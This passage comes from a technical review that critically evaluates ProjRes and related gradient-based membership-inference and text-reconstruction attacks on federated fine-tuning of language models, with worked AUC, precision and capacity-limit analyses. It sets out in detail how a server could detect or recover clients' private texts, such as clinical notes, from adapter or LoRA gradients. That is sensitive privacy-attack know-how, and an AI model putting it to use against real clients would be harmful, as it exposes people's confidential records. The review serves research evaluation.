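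ProjRes took 2.1 seconds to test all 36 layers of GPT2-Large, while no rival took more than 0.67 seconds. Deng and colleagues lacked the hardware to make these measurements on the full Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, so they kept only the first two layers of each. ProjRes took 0.43 and 0.56 seconds on these shortened models. At the same speed per layer, it would take about 7 seconds on the 32-layer Llama3-8B and about 13 on the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B.

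A server could reduce this considerably by attacking a single layer, which was enough on CoLA. Most of the time goes into decomposing the gradient, which the server needs to do only once per update, however many texts it tests. After that, checking a hospital's update against 10,000 notes would take one run of the model and one projection for each note.

The two-layer shortcut may also have affected the AUCs. Deng and colleagues mention it only for the resource measurements, but the accuracy tests also involved training, which usually needs more memory than an attack. They do not explain how they ran the full models for those tests. If they used two layers there too, the algebra behind ProjRes would be unchanged, but the older attacks could do worse because two layers of Llama would probably learn the task badly and leave less to detect. This may be one reason those attacks scored so close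 to chance on the two largest models.

### Fairness to the rival attacks

Deng and colleagues ran all the attacks under the same conditions, but they do not describe tuning the older ones for language models. Some of the older attacks' settings may have suited the new task poorly. For instance, FedMIA's usual averaging over rounds would have diluted the signal.

None of the seven rivals was the strongest type of membership attack, which trains many reference models without the target record to find out what loss is normal for that record when a model hasn't seen it. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) notes that this often takes too much compute for large models.

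Rita and colleagues avoid this extra computation by running the target model on similar records that were not in its training data. Their experiments used image classifiers and deliberately mislabelled targets, which models memorise more strongly. On CIFAR-10, with no defence and a false positive rate of 0.1%, their best version found 85.0% of members. An earlier method without this calibration found 23.4%, and an attack with reference models found 97.0%.

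Their best version also compares the target with an early checkpoint of the model, saved before it has memorised much. Rita and colleagues consider this impractical for most outside attackers, who have no access to checkpoints. A federated server already has the shared model from every round, so it would need nothing extra to use the method.

Better calibration would probably have raised the loss test's AUC on CoLA and SST-5, where clients had trained on their data more than once. It could not have helped much on Yelp-tip, because the model had not yet trained on most of the members when the client computed its gradient. ProjRes's margins on CoLA and SST-5 may therefore overstate its advantage over the best alternative, although calibrating the loss test would not change ProjRes's own AUC of 1.000.

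### Realism and replication

Splitting a dataset at random gives every client the same mixture of texts, but hospitals differ in their patients, specialties and note templates. ProjRes does not compare clients with one another, so these differences should affect it less than they affect FedMIA. The similarity of texts within each client probably matters more, since two notes from one ward can be much more alike than two random sentences from CoLA.

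Deng and colleagues count only exact matches as members, but their experiments hardly tested whether the attack can distinguish a member from a near-copy. The non-members were randomly chosen sentences, which are seldom near-copies of any of the 16 sentences in a batch. A harder test would use edited versions of members as the non-members, such as the same clinical note with a different dose.

All the ProjRes results above come from one research group, which includes six of the seven researchers behind UTR, the attack by Chen and colleagues. *DAGER* independently supports the algebra, but not these AUCs.

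Jiang and Shen, who work at another university, published the closest study to a replication in August 2026. They tested both adapters and LoRA on CoLA, SST-5 and IMDB, with the original batch size and numbers of clients, rounds and trials. Each client took one local step per round, which is equivalent to FedSGD. They also clipped the gradients, which scales down each whole gradient by one factor and does not change its span.

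Jiang and Shen found a clear gap when no defence was used, which shows that another group can reproduce the separation on the two smaller models. They report their AUCs only in graphs, so a precise comparison with the original figures is difficult. Their work does not extend the finding to real clients or longer records, or replicate the results for Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B.

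## What an AUC does and does not show about an attack

Deng and colleagues report AUCs from 0.731 to 1.000 for ProjRes. An AUC measures how well an attack ranks members above non-members. A patient would care more about how often the server is right when it names someone as a member, which an AUC alone does not show.

### An AUC worked out by hand

Suppose Attack 1 gives three members the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and three non-members 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. Matching every member with every non-member makes nine pairs. The members at 0.9 and 0.8 each outscore all three non-members, and the member at 0.3 outscores one. The member therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A tie would count as half a pair.

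The area under the ROC curve gives the same number. The attacker starts with a threshold above every score and lowers it past one record at a time. Each member passed raises the TPR by 1/3, and each non-member raises the FPR by 1/3.

| Score passed | Record | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Member | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.8 | Member | 0 | 2/3 |
| 0.6 | Non-member | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.5 | Non-member | 2/3 | 2/3 |
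| 0.3 | Member | 2/3 | 1 |
| 0.1 | Non-member | 1 | 1 |

The area under this curve consists of three strips, each 1/3 wide, with heights of 2/3, 2/3 and 1. They add up to 7/9.

Attack 2 gives the members scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and the non-members 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. It also puts seven pairs in the right order. However, it finds only one member before its first false positive, while Attack 1 finds two. If the attacker accepts one false positive, Attack 2 finds all three members and Attack 1 still finds two. The attacks have the same AUC, but which one is better depends on how many false positives the attacker can tolerate.

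### Sampling error with 200 texts

Each AUC for ProjRes comes from 100 members and 100 non-members, so luck affects it. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, use a standard formula for the size of this error. For an AUC of A, measured on n members and n non-members, the standard error is

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ + Q₂ − 2A²)] / n²}

For an attack with AUC A, Q₁ = A/(2 − A) estimates the chance that two random members both outscore the same non-member, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) estimates the chance that one member outscores two random non-members. About 95% of the time, the measured AUC falls within two standard errors of the true one.

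| AUC | Example | Standard error (n = 100) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | Guessing | 0.041 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| 0.731 | ProjRes, Llama3-8B, IMDB | 0.035 | 0.66 to 0.80 |
| 0.807 | ProjRes, BERT-Base, IMDB | 0.031 | 0.75 to 0.87 |
| 0.894 | ProjRes, BERT-Base, Yelp-tip | 0.023 | 0.85 to 0.94 |

Larger tests narrow these ranges slowly, because halving the standard error takes four times as many records. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, which reduced the standard error to about 0.013. The loss attack had an AUC of 0.513 on the smallest model tested, which is still consistent with guessing.

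ProjRes's narrowest lead, an AUC of 0.807 against FedMIA's 0.736, is also uncertain. If the two attacks' errors were independent, the difference would be only about 1.5 times its standard error. Both attacks were probably tested on the same texts, so a paired comparison could be more precise, but it would require each text's score from both attacks. This single result is uncertain, but ProjRes leads in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, and luck cannot explain that.

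For an AUC of 1.000, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is clearly too optimistic. It is better to calculate which false positive rates (FPRs) are consistent with the result. If the true FPR were 3%, the chance of no false positives among 100 non-members would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A perfect result on 100 non-members therefore rules out rates above roughly 3% at about 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 non-members with no false positives.

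Deng and colleagues had perfect results in eight combinations, with 800 non-members in total. Pooling them would lower the upper limit on the FPR to about 0.4%, but only if the FPR were similar across the models and datasets and the server could have set its thresholds in advance.

### ProjRes at different thresholds

Deng and colleagues also report accuracy and FPR for BERT-Base at six thresholds. They leave out the TPR, but it follows from the other two figures. With equal numbers of members and non-members, accuracy is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, so

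TPR = 2 × accuracy − 1 + FPR

| Threshold | CoLA TPR | CoLA FPR | Yelp-tip accuracy | Yelp-tip TPR | Yelp-tip FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 15% | 85.0% | 86% | 16% |
| 0.0005 to 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 92.0% | 84% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 97% | 0% | 87.5% | 75% | 0% |

On Yelp-tip, ProjRes found 84 of the 100 members with no false positives at a threshold of 0.01. Raising the threshold to 0.05 found only two more members and wrongly flagged 16 non-members.

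This is much more damaging than an AUC of 0.894 suggests. Suppose instead that the scores of members and non-members followed two bell curves of equal width, with centres d standard deviations apart. The formulas given by Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, then reduce to

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

TPR = Φ(d + Φ⁻¹(FPR))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.894 corresponds to d = 1.77, and such an attack would find 29% of members at a 1% FPR and 9% at 0.1%. Even if ProjRes's true FPR were 3%, the highest rate that its test leaves open, the bell-curve attack would find only 45% of members at that rate.

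If the threshold results and the AUC of 0.894 come from the same trials, the AUC averages near-certain detection of most members with failure on the rest. The 84 members that ProjRes found outscored every non-member, so they contribute 0.84 to the AUC. The 16 it missed could have added up to 0.16 but added only 0.054, so on average they outscored about a third of the non-members, which is no better than guessing.

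Across eleven datasets, the window-based attack of Chen and colleagues had an average AUC of 0.839, not far below that of ProjRes on Yelp-tip, but it found only 14.6% of members at a 1% FPR.

### Low false positive rates or the whole curve

Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers should report the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and plot the ROC curve on logarithmic axes to make this region visible. They compare two hypothetical attacks with the same accuracy. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about every user. The first attack violates the privacy of the users it identifies, but the second is practically useless.

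Their own test of the loss attack shows that this problem occurs in practice. The attack was right about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where its predictions of membership should have been most reliable. It was always right about the 1% with the highest losses, so it was good at recognising non-members. At a 0.1% FPR, it found no members.

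Sometimes an attack cannot reach a low false positive rate (FPR) at any useful threshold. In one experiment in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020), about 3,500 non-members had a loss of exactly zero, so the loss attack's FPR could not go below about 33%. *ImpMIA* (2025) compares two attacks on CIFAR-10 that both had an AUC of about 0.81, but one failed at low FPRs.

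The AUC is still useful because it needs no threshold, so researchers can compare attacks whose scores are on different scales, such as residuals and cosines. In small tests, it is also more stable than the TPR at a low FPR because it uses every record. With 100 non-members, the lowest non-zero FPR is 1%, and a single unusual text determines the TPR at that rate. Jälkö and colleagues think AUCs for individual records are probably more stable than TPRs at low FPRs, but they acknowledge that an AUC may miss leaks that occur with low probability.

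As a compromise, *LeakBoost* (2026) reports a partial AUC that covers only the low-FPR end of the curve, along with the full AUC for comparison with earlier work. Differential privacy limits the TPR at every FPR, so for defences based on it, reporting both the TPR and the FPR also lets readers compare the results directly with the guarantee.

#### Averages over different records

Both measures usually average over many records, which can conceal a high risk to some of them. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models for each of seven medical datasets, using different random sets of patients. They calculated an AUC for every record by comparing models trained with and without it. Some patients had AUCs close to 1 even though the overall AUC was close to chance. The overall results did not reveal these patients even at an FPR of 0.01%.

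In a dermatology dataset, no patients had an AUC of at least 0.95 with the smallest model, but about one in ten did with the largest. These attacks used only the finished models' predictions, so the figures do not apply to ProjRes, though the same method could be used to study it. A researcher could place the same text in many random batches and measure how often ProjRes detects it. This would show whether the 16 missed Yelp-tip members are always hard to detect or were missed because of the other texts in their batches.

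False positive rates can vary between records in the same way. Jälkö and colleagues prove that the FPR of a pooled test is the average of the FPRs for individual records. An FPR of 1% could mean that every note has a 1% chance of a false match, or that a tenth of the notes have a 10% chance and the rest have none. For ProjRes, notes that closely follow a hospital's standard template would probably be the most likely to be falsely matched.

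### How many accusations would be right

Deng and colleagues tested equal numbers of members and non-members, but a real server might search a large collection for a few members. For example, it might have 1,000 notes, exactly one of which was in the client's batch. With the 84% TPR from Yelp-tip and a 1% FPR, which that experiment cannot rule out, the attack would flag on average 0.84 members and 9.99 non-members, so fewer than 8% of the flagged notes would be members.

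The general formula for this share, called precision, appears in Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*. If a fraction π of the candidates are members,

precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

The table below gives the precision for a TPR of 84%.

| Members among candidates | FPR 3% | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% |
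|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 76% | 90% | 99% |
| 1% | 22% | 46% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 8% | 46% |

Which row applies depends on what the attacker already knows. The 1% row applies to a server that has copies of all 1,600 of a hospital's notes and is looking for the 16 in the current batch. The 50% row applies if an attacker already has other reasons to think a particular note is as likely as not to be in the batch. In that case, a match would be strong evidence that the note is there.

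Jebreel and colleagues require a precision of at least 95% when 10% of the candidates are members, because a less precise attack would let people plausibly deny that their records were used. This is one of several conditions they set for a genuine privacy threat. They conclude that existing attacks do not meet all of them on realistic data and models, though the attacks they reviewed targeted finished classifiers. With a TPR of 84%, ProjRes would need an FPR below about 0.5% to reach 95% precision, and showing this would take a test on about 600 non-members with no false positives. We therefore cannot tell from the existing results whether ProjRes meets the precision requirement.

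The attacker must also choose a threshold without knowing which candidates are members. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) tested an attack that uses reference models, setting its thresholds on the attacker's own models and assuming that at most 10% of candidates were members. The attack's precision often fell from near-perfect to much lower.

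Choosing a threshold should be easier with ProjRes, because a member's residual is close to zero whatever the client's data look like. On both CoLA and Yelp-tip, any threshold from 0.0005 to 0.01 gave the same result. However, if the server estimates its false positive rate on public text, the estimate may be too low, because that text may resemble the client's records less than other patients' notes do.

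### The choice of non-members

An AUC can be high because the non-members are easy to recognise, even if the attack reveals nothing about training. On WikiMIA, a benchmark for language models, the members are Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the non-members are articles from after 2023. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a simple classifier learned to distinguish old articles from new ones using only their words, without access to the language model. It found 94.7% of members at a 5% FPR, far more than the best attack on that benchmark.

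*FiMMIA* (2025) ran similar checks on recent text and image benchmarks and found severe differences between members and non-members in most of them. Removing duplicates can also create such differences, because some researchers discard non-members that overlap with the training data but leave the training data unchanged. On some datasets prepared this way, word counts alone gave an AUC of up to 0.86. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) describes a related study in which the main attacks on a family of language models performed close to chance, and the results depended on how the researchers selected non-members.

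Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by using the random order in which a model processes its training data. They took an intermediate version of the model and treated the texts it had already processed as members and the texts that came later in training as non-members. Classifiers without access to the model had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505. None of the six published attacks did significantly better than chance on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

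A random split of one dataset gives the same protection, provided that members and non-members come from the same pool. Deng and colleagues did not state where their non-members came from, but their results for the older attacks give some evidence that the two groups did not differ greatly in style. A large difference would probably have affected the loss, and the loss attack had an average AUC of only about 0.51 on the two largest models.

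ProjRes is also less exposed to this problem than a loss-based attack. At a fixed threshold, its TPR depends only on the members' residuals, so easy non-members can affect only the FPR. They can make it look too low because a text from an unrelated source would usually lie further from the gradient span than another note from the same hospital.

Duplicate texts can produce misleading false positives even when the split is random. Yelp-tip has 1.3 million mostly short comments, so it probably contains some identical ones. If one copy is in the batch and another serves as a non-member, both have the same hidden vector and pass the test. The non-member copy would count as a false positive even though the batch did contain that exact text. Wang and colleagues recommend removing duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it.

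A random split also may not match the attacker's situation. Knolle and colleagues attacked two public chest X-ray models using members from one hospital's dataset and non-members from another's, and got AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. They point out that real attackers should expect such differences between members and non-members. For a federated server, however, recognising a hospital's style shows only where a note was written. A test of whether the server can tell which notes the hospital trained on should use other notes from the same hospital as non-members.

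### Membership in a batch and in the whole dataset

The members in Deng and colleagues' trials came from the current batch of 16, but an attacker usually wants to know whether the client ever trained on a record. A single batch contains 5.6% of a client's 285 sentences in CoLA and 0.04% of a client's 44,000 comments in Yelp-tip, so failing to find a record in one round is very weak evidence that it is absent from the client's dataset.

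The server can repeat the test every round and call a record a member of the dataset if it passes at least once. A client with 285 sentences completes a pass over its data in 18 rounds. If false positives are independent and occur 1% of the time in each round, the chance of at least one during the pass is

1 − 0.99¹⁸ = 17%

Keeping this chance at 1% would require an FPR of about 0.06% per round. For Yelp-tip, where one pass takes about 2,750 rounds, it would require an FPR of about 0.0004%, or one in 270,000. A test with 100 non-members cannot show whether ProjRes comes close to either figure.

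Members are easier to identify over several passes of the data, since each member appears once per pass. Suppose the server requires at least one match in each of three passes over the 285 sentences. With an FPR of 1% per round, the chance of wrongly flagging a non-member falls from 17% for one pass to about 0.5% for three. With a TPR of 84%, the server would find about 65% of members, and with the perfect TPR that ProjRes had on CoLA, it would find all of them.

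This calculation depends on the errors being independent. If a non-member passes because it closely resembles one of the client's records, it will probably pass again whenever that record reappears. Repeating the test would remove random errors but leave these systematic ones, which may be the most common kind among notes written from a template.

Some clients draw a new random batch each round instead of working through their data in order. For a client with N records and batches of b, the chance that it has used a particular record at least once after R rounds is

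1 − (1 − b/N)ᴿ

After 50 rounds, the chance that a given record in a client's data has appeared in at least one training batch is 94% for a client with 285 CoLA sentences and 1.8% for one with 44,000 Yelp-tip comments. If an accurate attack found no match in those rounds, the server could be fairly confident that the CoLA client did not have the record, but it would have learned almost nothing about whether the Yelp-tip client did.

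## Does the trainable module have room for every token in the batch?

The projection test is exact only if the trainable layer has room for every token vector in the batch. Deng and colleagues state the condition for a batch of p token vectors as

p ≤ min(n − 1, m)

where n is the layer's input width and m its output width. If p exceeds m, members no longer have residuals of zero, and if p reaches n while m is at least as large, every text can pass.

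Deng and colleagues call the attack ineffective beyond the limit, but they prove only that the exact test fails there. Members could still have smaller residuals than non-members on average.

### How many sentences fit

Sixteen sentences of 20 tokens give p = 320. They fit in the BERT-Base adapter from the main experiments, which is 384 wide, but a LoRA module of rank 8 or 16 is too small for even one sentence.

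Ranks vary widely in this literature. *FedPETuning* (Zhang and colleagues) used ranks of 8 or 16. *FEDSPY-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) attacked LoRA modules of rank 32 and adapters of width 32. *DAGER* used rank 256 in its LoRA experiment, and Deng and colleagues used rank 2,560 in theirs on Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows how many whole texts fit within each limit.

| Module | Outputs (m) | Sentences of 20 tokens | Notes of 200 tokens |
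|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| LoRA or adapter, width 32 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 256 | 12 | 1 |
| BERT-Base adapter, half width | 384 | 19 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B adapter or LoRA, half width | 2,560 | 128 | 12 |

A batch of 16 clinical notes with 200 tokens each exceeds the limit for every module in the table.

At rank 2,560, LoRA saves no parameters, because the matrices A and B together have 26.2 million, exactly as many as the 5,120 × 5,120 query matrix they modify. A client would have no reason to use such a module, so results for it are weak evidence about LoRA in practice. The adapters are more realistic. In BERT-Base they add about 6% to the model's 110 million parameters, which is near the top of the range that Houlsby and colleagues tested. However, they are half as wide as the model, and Deng and colleagues describe adapters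 in general as much narrower than the model.

It is unclear whether the LoRA result in *DAGER* falls within the limit, because the paper is inconsistent about the batch size. The text gives a batch size of 4, or about 84 tokens of film reviews, which is well below the rank of 256. The caption of the results table implies a batch size of 16, or about 336 tokens, which is more than the rank allows.

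### Residuals beyond the limit

The earlier two-token example shows what happens when a module is too narrow. The batch contains x₁ = (1, 0, 1) and x₂ = (0, 1, 1), and with two outputs both tokens have a residual of zero. If the layer has only the first output, the client sends the single column x₁ + x₂ = (1, 1, 2), and the gradient span shrinks from a plane to a line. If it has only the second output, the client sends 2x₁ − x₂ = (2, −1, 1) instead.

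| Candidate | In the batch? | Residual, first output only | Residual, second output only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1) | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0) | No | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 2) | No | 0 | 3 |

With the first output, both members have a residual of 1 and the non-member (1, 1, 0) has a residual of 2, so the residual still partly separates members from non-members. But the other non-member, (1, 1, 2), looks more like a member than the members do. With the second output, the member (0, 1, 1) has the same residual as a non-member. The test is now statistical, and its result for a given record depends on how the loss weighted that record's tokens.

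A simple model gives a rough idea of the signal's strength. Suppose the batch's hidden vectors are orthogonal, the gradient's r columns are random mixtures of them, and a non-member's vector points in a random direction. On average, the gradient span captures r/p of a member's squared length and r/n of a non-member's. The member's share is therefore n/p times the non-member's at any rank, but a higher rank makes the shares vary less from text to text, so the two groups overlap less.

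| Width n | Tokens p | Rank r | Member's share | Non-member's share | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 320 | 8 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 0.88 | 40% |
| 768 | 320 | 16 | 5.0% | 2.1% | 0.96 | 65% |
| 4,096 | 3,200 | 8 | 0.25% | 0.20% | 0.63 | 5% |
| 4,096 | 3,200 | 16 | 0.50% | 0.39% | 0.69 | 7% |

These figures are only illustrative. In this model, a rank-8 module leaks a good deal about 16 short sentences and very little about 16 clinical notes. A real server could do better by combining several layers, or worse because real hidden vectors are far from perpendicular. With cosines between 0.91 and 1, most of each vector's length lies in a direction that all texts share, and even a narrow module captures that direction for both members and non-members.

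The recommended threshold of 0.01 would also miss every member in the first row of the table, because a member's residual there is still almost as long as its whole hidden vector. The server would instead have to work out what residuals to expect from non-members, using similar texts that it knows were not in the batch.

### The limit in text reconstruction

*DAGER* shows the limit most clearly. Its experiments mostly attack the gradients of square query matrices, so the number of tokens has to stay below the model's width. The table below combines the paper's ROUGE-1 scores with token counts estimated from average lengths of 7.7 for CoLA and 21 for Rotten Tomatoes.

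| Model (width) | Dataset | Batch size | Approximate tokens | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (768) | CoLA | 64 | 490 | 100.0 |
| GPT-2 (768) | CoLA | 128 | 990 | 30.3 |
| GPT-2 (768) | Rotten Tomatoes | 32 | 670 | 98.0 |
| GPT-2 (768) | Rotten Tomatoes | 64 | 1,340 | 2.8 |
| GPT-2 Large (1,280) | Rotten Tomatoes | 64 | 1,340 | 44.1 |
| Llama-2 7B (4,096) | Rotten Tomatoes | 128 | 2,690 | 99.7 |

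Reconstruction is almost perfect below the limit and collapses soon after it. The CoLA score of 30.3 depends on a workaround. When a batch's gradient fills the whole space, the attack keeps only the 748 strongest directions so some candidates can still fail the test. Without this step, the attack recovered nothing from those batches.

### ProjRes on batches of up to 1,024 sentences

ProjRes does not collapse in the same way. Deng and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-14B and SST-5, with batches of 1 to 1,024 sentences and five trainable modules: the down-projection in the feed-forward block, the query matrix, two adapters, and the rank-2,560 LoRA module alongside the query matrix. Every AUC was 1.000 for batches of up to 64 sentences. In the table, the number after each module is its output width, and the token counts assume 19.1 tokens per sentence.

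| Batch size | Approximate tokens | Down-projection (5,120) | Query (5,120) | Adapter (4,267) | Adapter (2,560) | LoRA (2,560) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1,200 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 128 | 2,400 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.983 | 0.998 |
| 256 | 4,900 | 0.992 | 0.987 | 0.972 | 0.947 | 0.988 |
| 384 | 7,300 | 0.967 | 0.953 | 0.980 | 0.711 | 0.901 |
| 512 | 9,800 | 0.970 | 0.934 | 0.801 | 0.768 | 0.957 |
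| 640 | 12,200 | 0.967 | 0.953 | 0.980 | 0.711 | 0.901 |
| 786 | 15,000 | 0.970 | 0.934 | 0.801 | 0.768 | 0.957 |
| 896 | 17,100 | 0.963 | 0.943 | 0.946 | 0.696 | 0.949 |
| 1,024 | 19,600 | 0.963 | 0.953 | 0.744 | 0.637 | 0.958 |

Some of these figures are probably wrong. The results for batches of 384 and 640 are identical for all five modules, and so are those for 512 and 786. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so someone probably copied results from one batch size to another. The 786 also looks like a misprint for 768, since the neighbouring sizes are all multiples of 128. The results for 256, 896 and 1,024 do not have this problem and are enough to show the overall pattern.

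A module's nominal size is a poor guide to how much it leaks. Deng and colleagues conclude that larger modules leak more, and at the largest batch size the wider adapter does have a higher AUC (0.744) than the narrower one (0.637). But the LoRA module, which has as many outputs as the narrower adapter, has an AUC of 0.958.

#### Inactive neurons

Deng and colleagues attribute this to the outputs that the adapter's activation function leaves inactive, which is also how they explain the attack's gradual decline on Yelp-tip. An adapter with 2,560 outputs may have far fewer useful ones, whereas LoRA keeps all of its columns.

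Large batches may not reduce this problem. One token is enough to switch an output on, but the hidden vectors are so similar that they may all leave the same outputs off. The number of active outputs also changes during training, which might explain why the wider adapter's AUC drops from 0.946 at 896 sentences to 0.744 at 1,024.

In tests of UTR, the text reconstruction attack on adapters, however, Chen and colleagues replaced ReLU with GELU, a smoother function that rarely switches an output off completely. Reconstruction fell by about 15%, when it should have risen if inactive outputs were the main obstacle.

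#### Why the attack survives so many tokens

A batch of 1,024 sentences has nearly four times as many tokens as the model's width of 5,120. The AUC was 0.953, but it would have been close to 0.5 if every token had contributed to the query matrix's gradient, because the span would have filled the whole space and every text would have passed.

This is probably because far fewer tokens contribute to the gradient at the last layer, though this is only an inference. An adapter's gradient there contains only the one position per sentence that the classifier reads. The same is true of the last layer's query matrix, since the other positions' queries do not affect the vector that the classifier reads. A batch of 1,024 sentences would contribute only 1,024 vectors there, and even the narrowest module in the table has room for them. Deng and colleagues attack each layer separately, so the last layer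 could supply most of the signal.

This would also explain why the reconstruction attack in *DAGER* fails so abruptly. The attack needs the first two attention layers, where every token affects the loss through later layers. The escape would not be available when a client trains the model to predict the next token, because nearly every position then has its own loss.

The main difficulty for this explanation is the IMDB result. Sixteen film reviews would contribute only 16 vectors at the last layer, so ProjRes should have been perfect on IMDB too, but its AUC for Qwen2.5-14B was 0.867. The rule for combining layers might be responsible, if weak results from earlier layers diluted a strong one from the last. Separate results for each layer would show whether this happened.

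#### Wider inputs

Unlike the other modules, the feed-forward down-projection takes inputs that are wider than the model's hidden vectors. In BERT-Base, for example, the feed-forward block expands each vector from 768 numbers to 3,072 before shrinking it again. Deng and colleagues argue that this expansion does not help the attacker, because multiplying vectors by a matrix cannot increase the number of independent directions among them.

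That is true of the multiplication, but the block then applies a nonlinear function, which can create new independent directions. With wider inputs, the gradient span takes up a smaller part of the space, so non-members are less likely to pass by chance. The down-projection had the highest AUC at 1,024 sentences, but its lead of 0.005 over LoRA is well within sampling error.

### Text length and padding

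ProjRes probably scores low on IMDB because the reviews are long. An average batch of 16 has about 3,740 tokens, more than any adapter in the main experiments can hold.

| Model | Adapter width | Tokens per output, IMDB | AUC, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 384 | 9.7 | 0.807 |
| GPT2-Large | 640 | 5.8 | 0.819 |
| Llama3-8B | 2,048 | 1.8 | 0.731 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2,560 | 1.5 | 0.867 |

All four AUCs are below 1, as the limit would suggest, but they can't be predicted from how far the tokens exceed the available room. Llama3-8B comes much closer than BERT-Base to having room for every token but has a lower AUC.

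With the 2,560-wide adapter on Qwen2.5-14B, 256 SST-5 sentences containing about 4,900 tokens gave an AUC of 0.947, while 16 IMDB reviews containing fewer tokens gave 0.867. Long texts must therefore cause some difficulty beyond their effect on p. Truncation is one possible cause, since the longest review has 2,470 tokens and BERT-Base accepts only 512. If the server and client cut a review at different points, its last token and hidden vectors would differ, and a member could fail the test.

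Padding, which Deng and colleagues blame for the lower AUC on Yelp-tip, is also a poor explanation. Even if masking did not keep the blank tokens out of the gradient, two results would not fit:

- On BERT-Base, a padded batch of 16 would exceed the adapter's 384 outputs whenever its longest text had more than 24 tokens. Almost every SST-5 batch would do so, since its sentences average 19 tokens and run up to 52, yet ProjRes had an AUC of 1.000 on SST-5.
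- On Qwen2.5-14B, the longest Yelp-tip comment has 113 tokens, so a fully padded batch would have at most 1,808. The adapter has 2,560 outputs and would always have enough room, yet the AUC was 0.933.

Something other than a shortage of room must therefore lower the AUC on Yelp-tip, at least on the largest model. At the recommended threshold, ProjRes's only errors on BERT-Base were missed members, so some members' vectors are missing from the span. Inactive outputs could cause this, as could the model's very small errors on easy comments.

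### Reconstruction attacks on narrower modules

UTR follows the capacity limit more closely than ProjRes does. Chen and colleagues prove that UTR can recover at most as many independent hidden vectors as the adapter's inner width. They tested this on CoLA in 1,280 trials, with batches of 1 to 256 sentences, and the number of recovered tokens levelled off slightly below that width.

On GPT2-Large, where the adapter has 640 outputs, UTR reconstructed batches of 32 film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes perfectly but recovered nothing from batches of 64. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT's left-to-right attention may be the cause. A simpler explanation is that the adapter doesn't have room for all the tokens in the larger batch. UTR worked with batches of 128 on Qwen2.5-7B, which has the same kind of attention but a wider adapter.

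A few perfect scores came from batches that exceed the nominal limit. On GPT2-Large, UTR reconstructed 128 CoLA sentences, which have about 990 tokens. Repeated words may explain this. An embedding adapter receives the same vector each time a word appears in the same position, so repetitions take up no extra room. This explanation applies only to UTR's first stage, because hidden vectors in the second stage also depend on the surrounding text.

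Reconstruction got steadily worse as Chen and colleagues narrowed the adapters to an eighth of the model's width. They describe an inner width of 512 in a model of width 4,096 as typical in practice, and say a large batch contains thousands of tokens. By their theorem, UTR could recover only a fraction of such a batch.

#### Modules of width 32

Meerza and colleagues tested much smaller modules. Their attack, FedSpy-LLM, starts with dummy hidden vectors and adjusts them until they produce a gradient like the client's. A penalty pulls the dummy vectors towards the gradient span, and a final stage puts the recovered words in order. For small modules, they add a second penalty on the directions outside the span, but as they describe it, this penalises the same residual as the first.

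Both penalties rely on a theorem that the input vectors lie in the gradient's span whenever the gradient has reduced rank. The two-token example with a single output is a counterexample, since its gradient has rank 1 and neither input lies in the span. When the batch exceeds the capacity limit, the penalties therefore pull the attack away from the true vectors.

The attack still recovered much of the text. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for batches of four. MIMIC-III is a set of hospital records, which the model learned to continue word by word.

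| Model and dataset | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 32 | Adapter, width 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, CoLA | 91.6 | 72.5 | 49.6 |
| GPT-2, CoLA | 94.3 | 61.9 | 45.7 |
| Llama-2 7B, CoLA | 96.6 | 55.7 | 41.1 |
| BERT-Base, Rotten Tomatoes | 76.9 | 61.5 | 46.1 |
| GPT-2, Rotten Tomatoes | 91.2 | 73.1 | 54.7 |
| BERT-Base, MIMIC-III | 66.9 | 53.6 | 40.1 |
| GPT-2, MIMIC-III | 88.1 | 66.1 | 54.1 |

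Small modules reduced the leak in every row but never removed it. Adapters always leaked less than LoRA of the same width, which fits the idea that inactive outputs waste some of the adapters' capacity.

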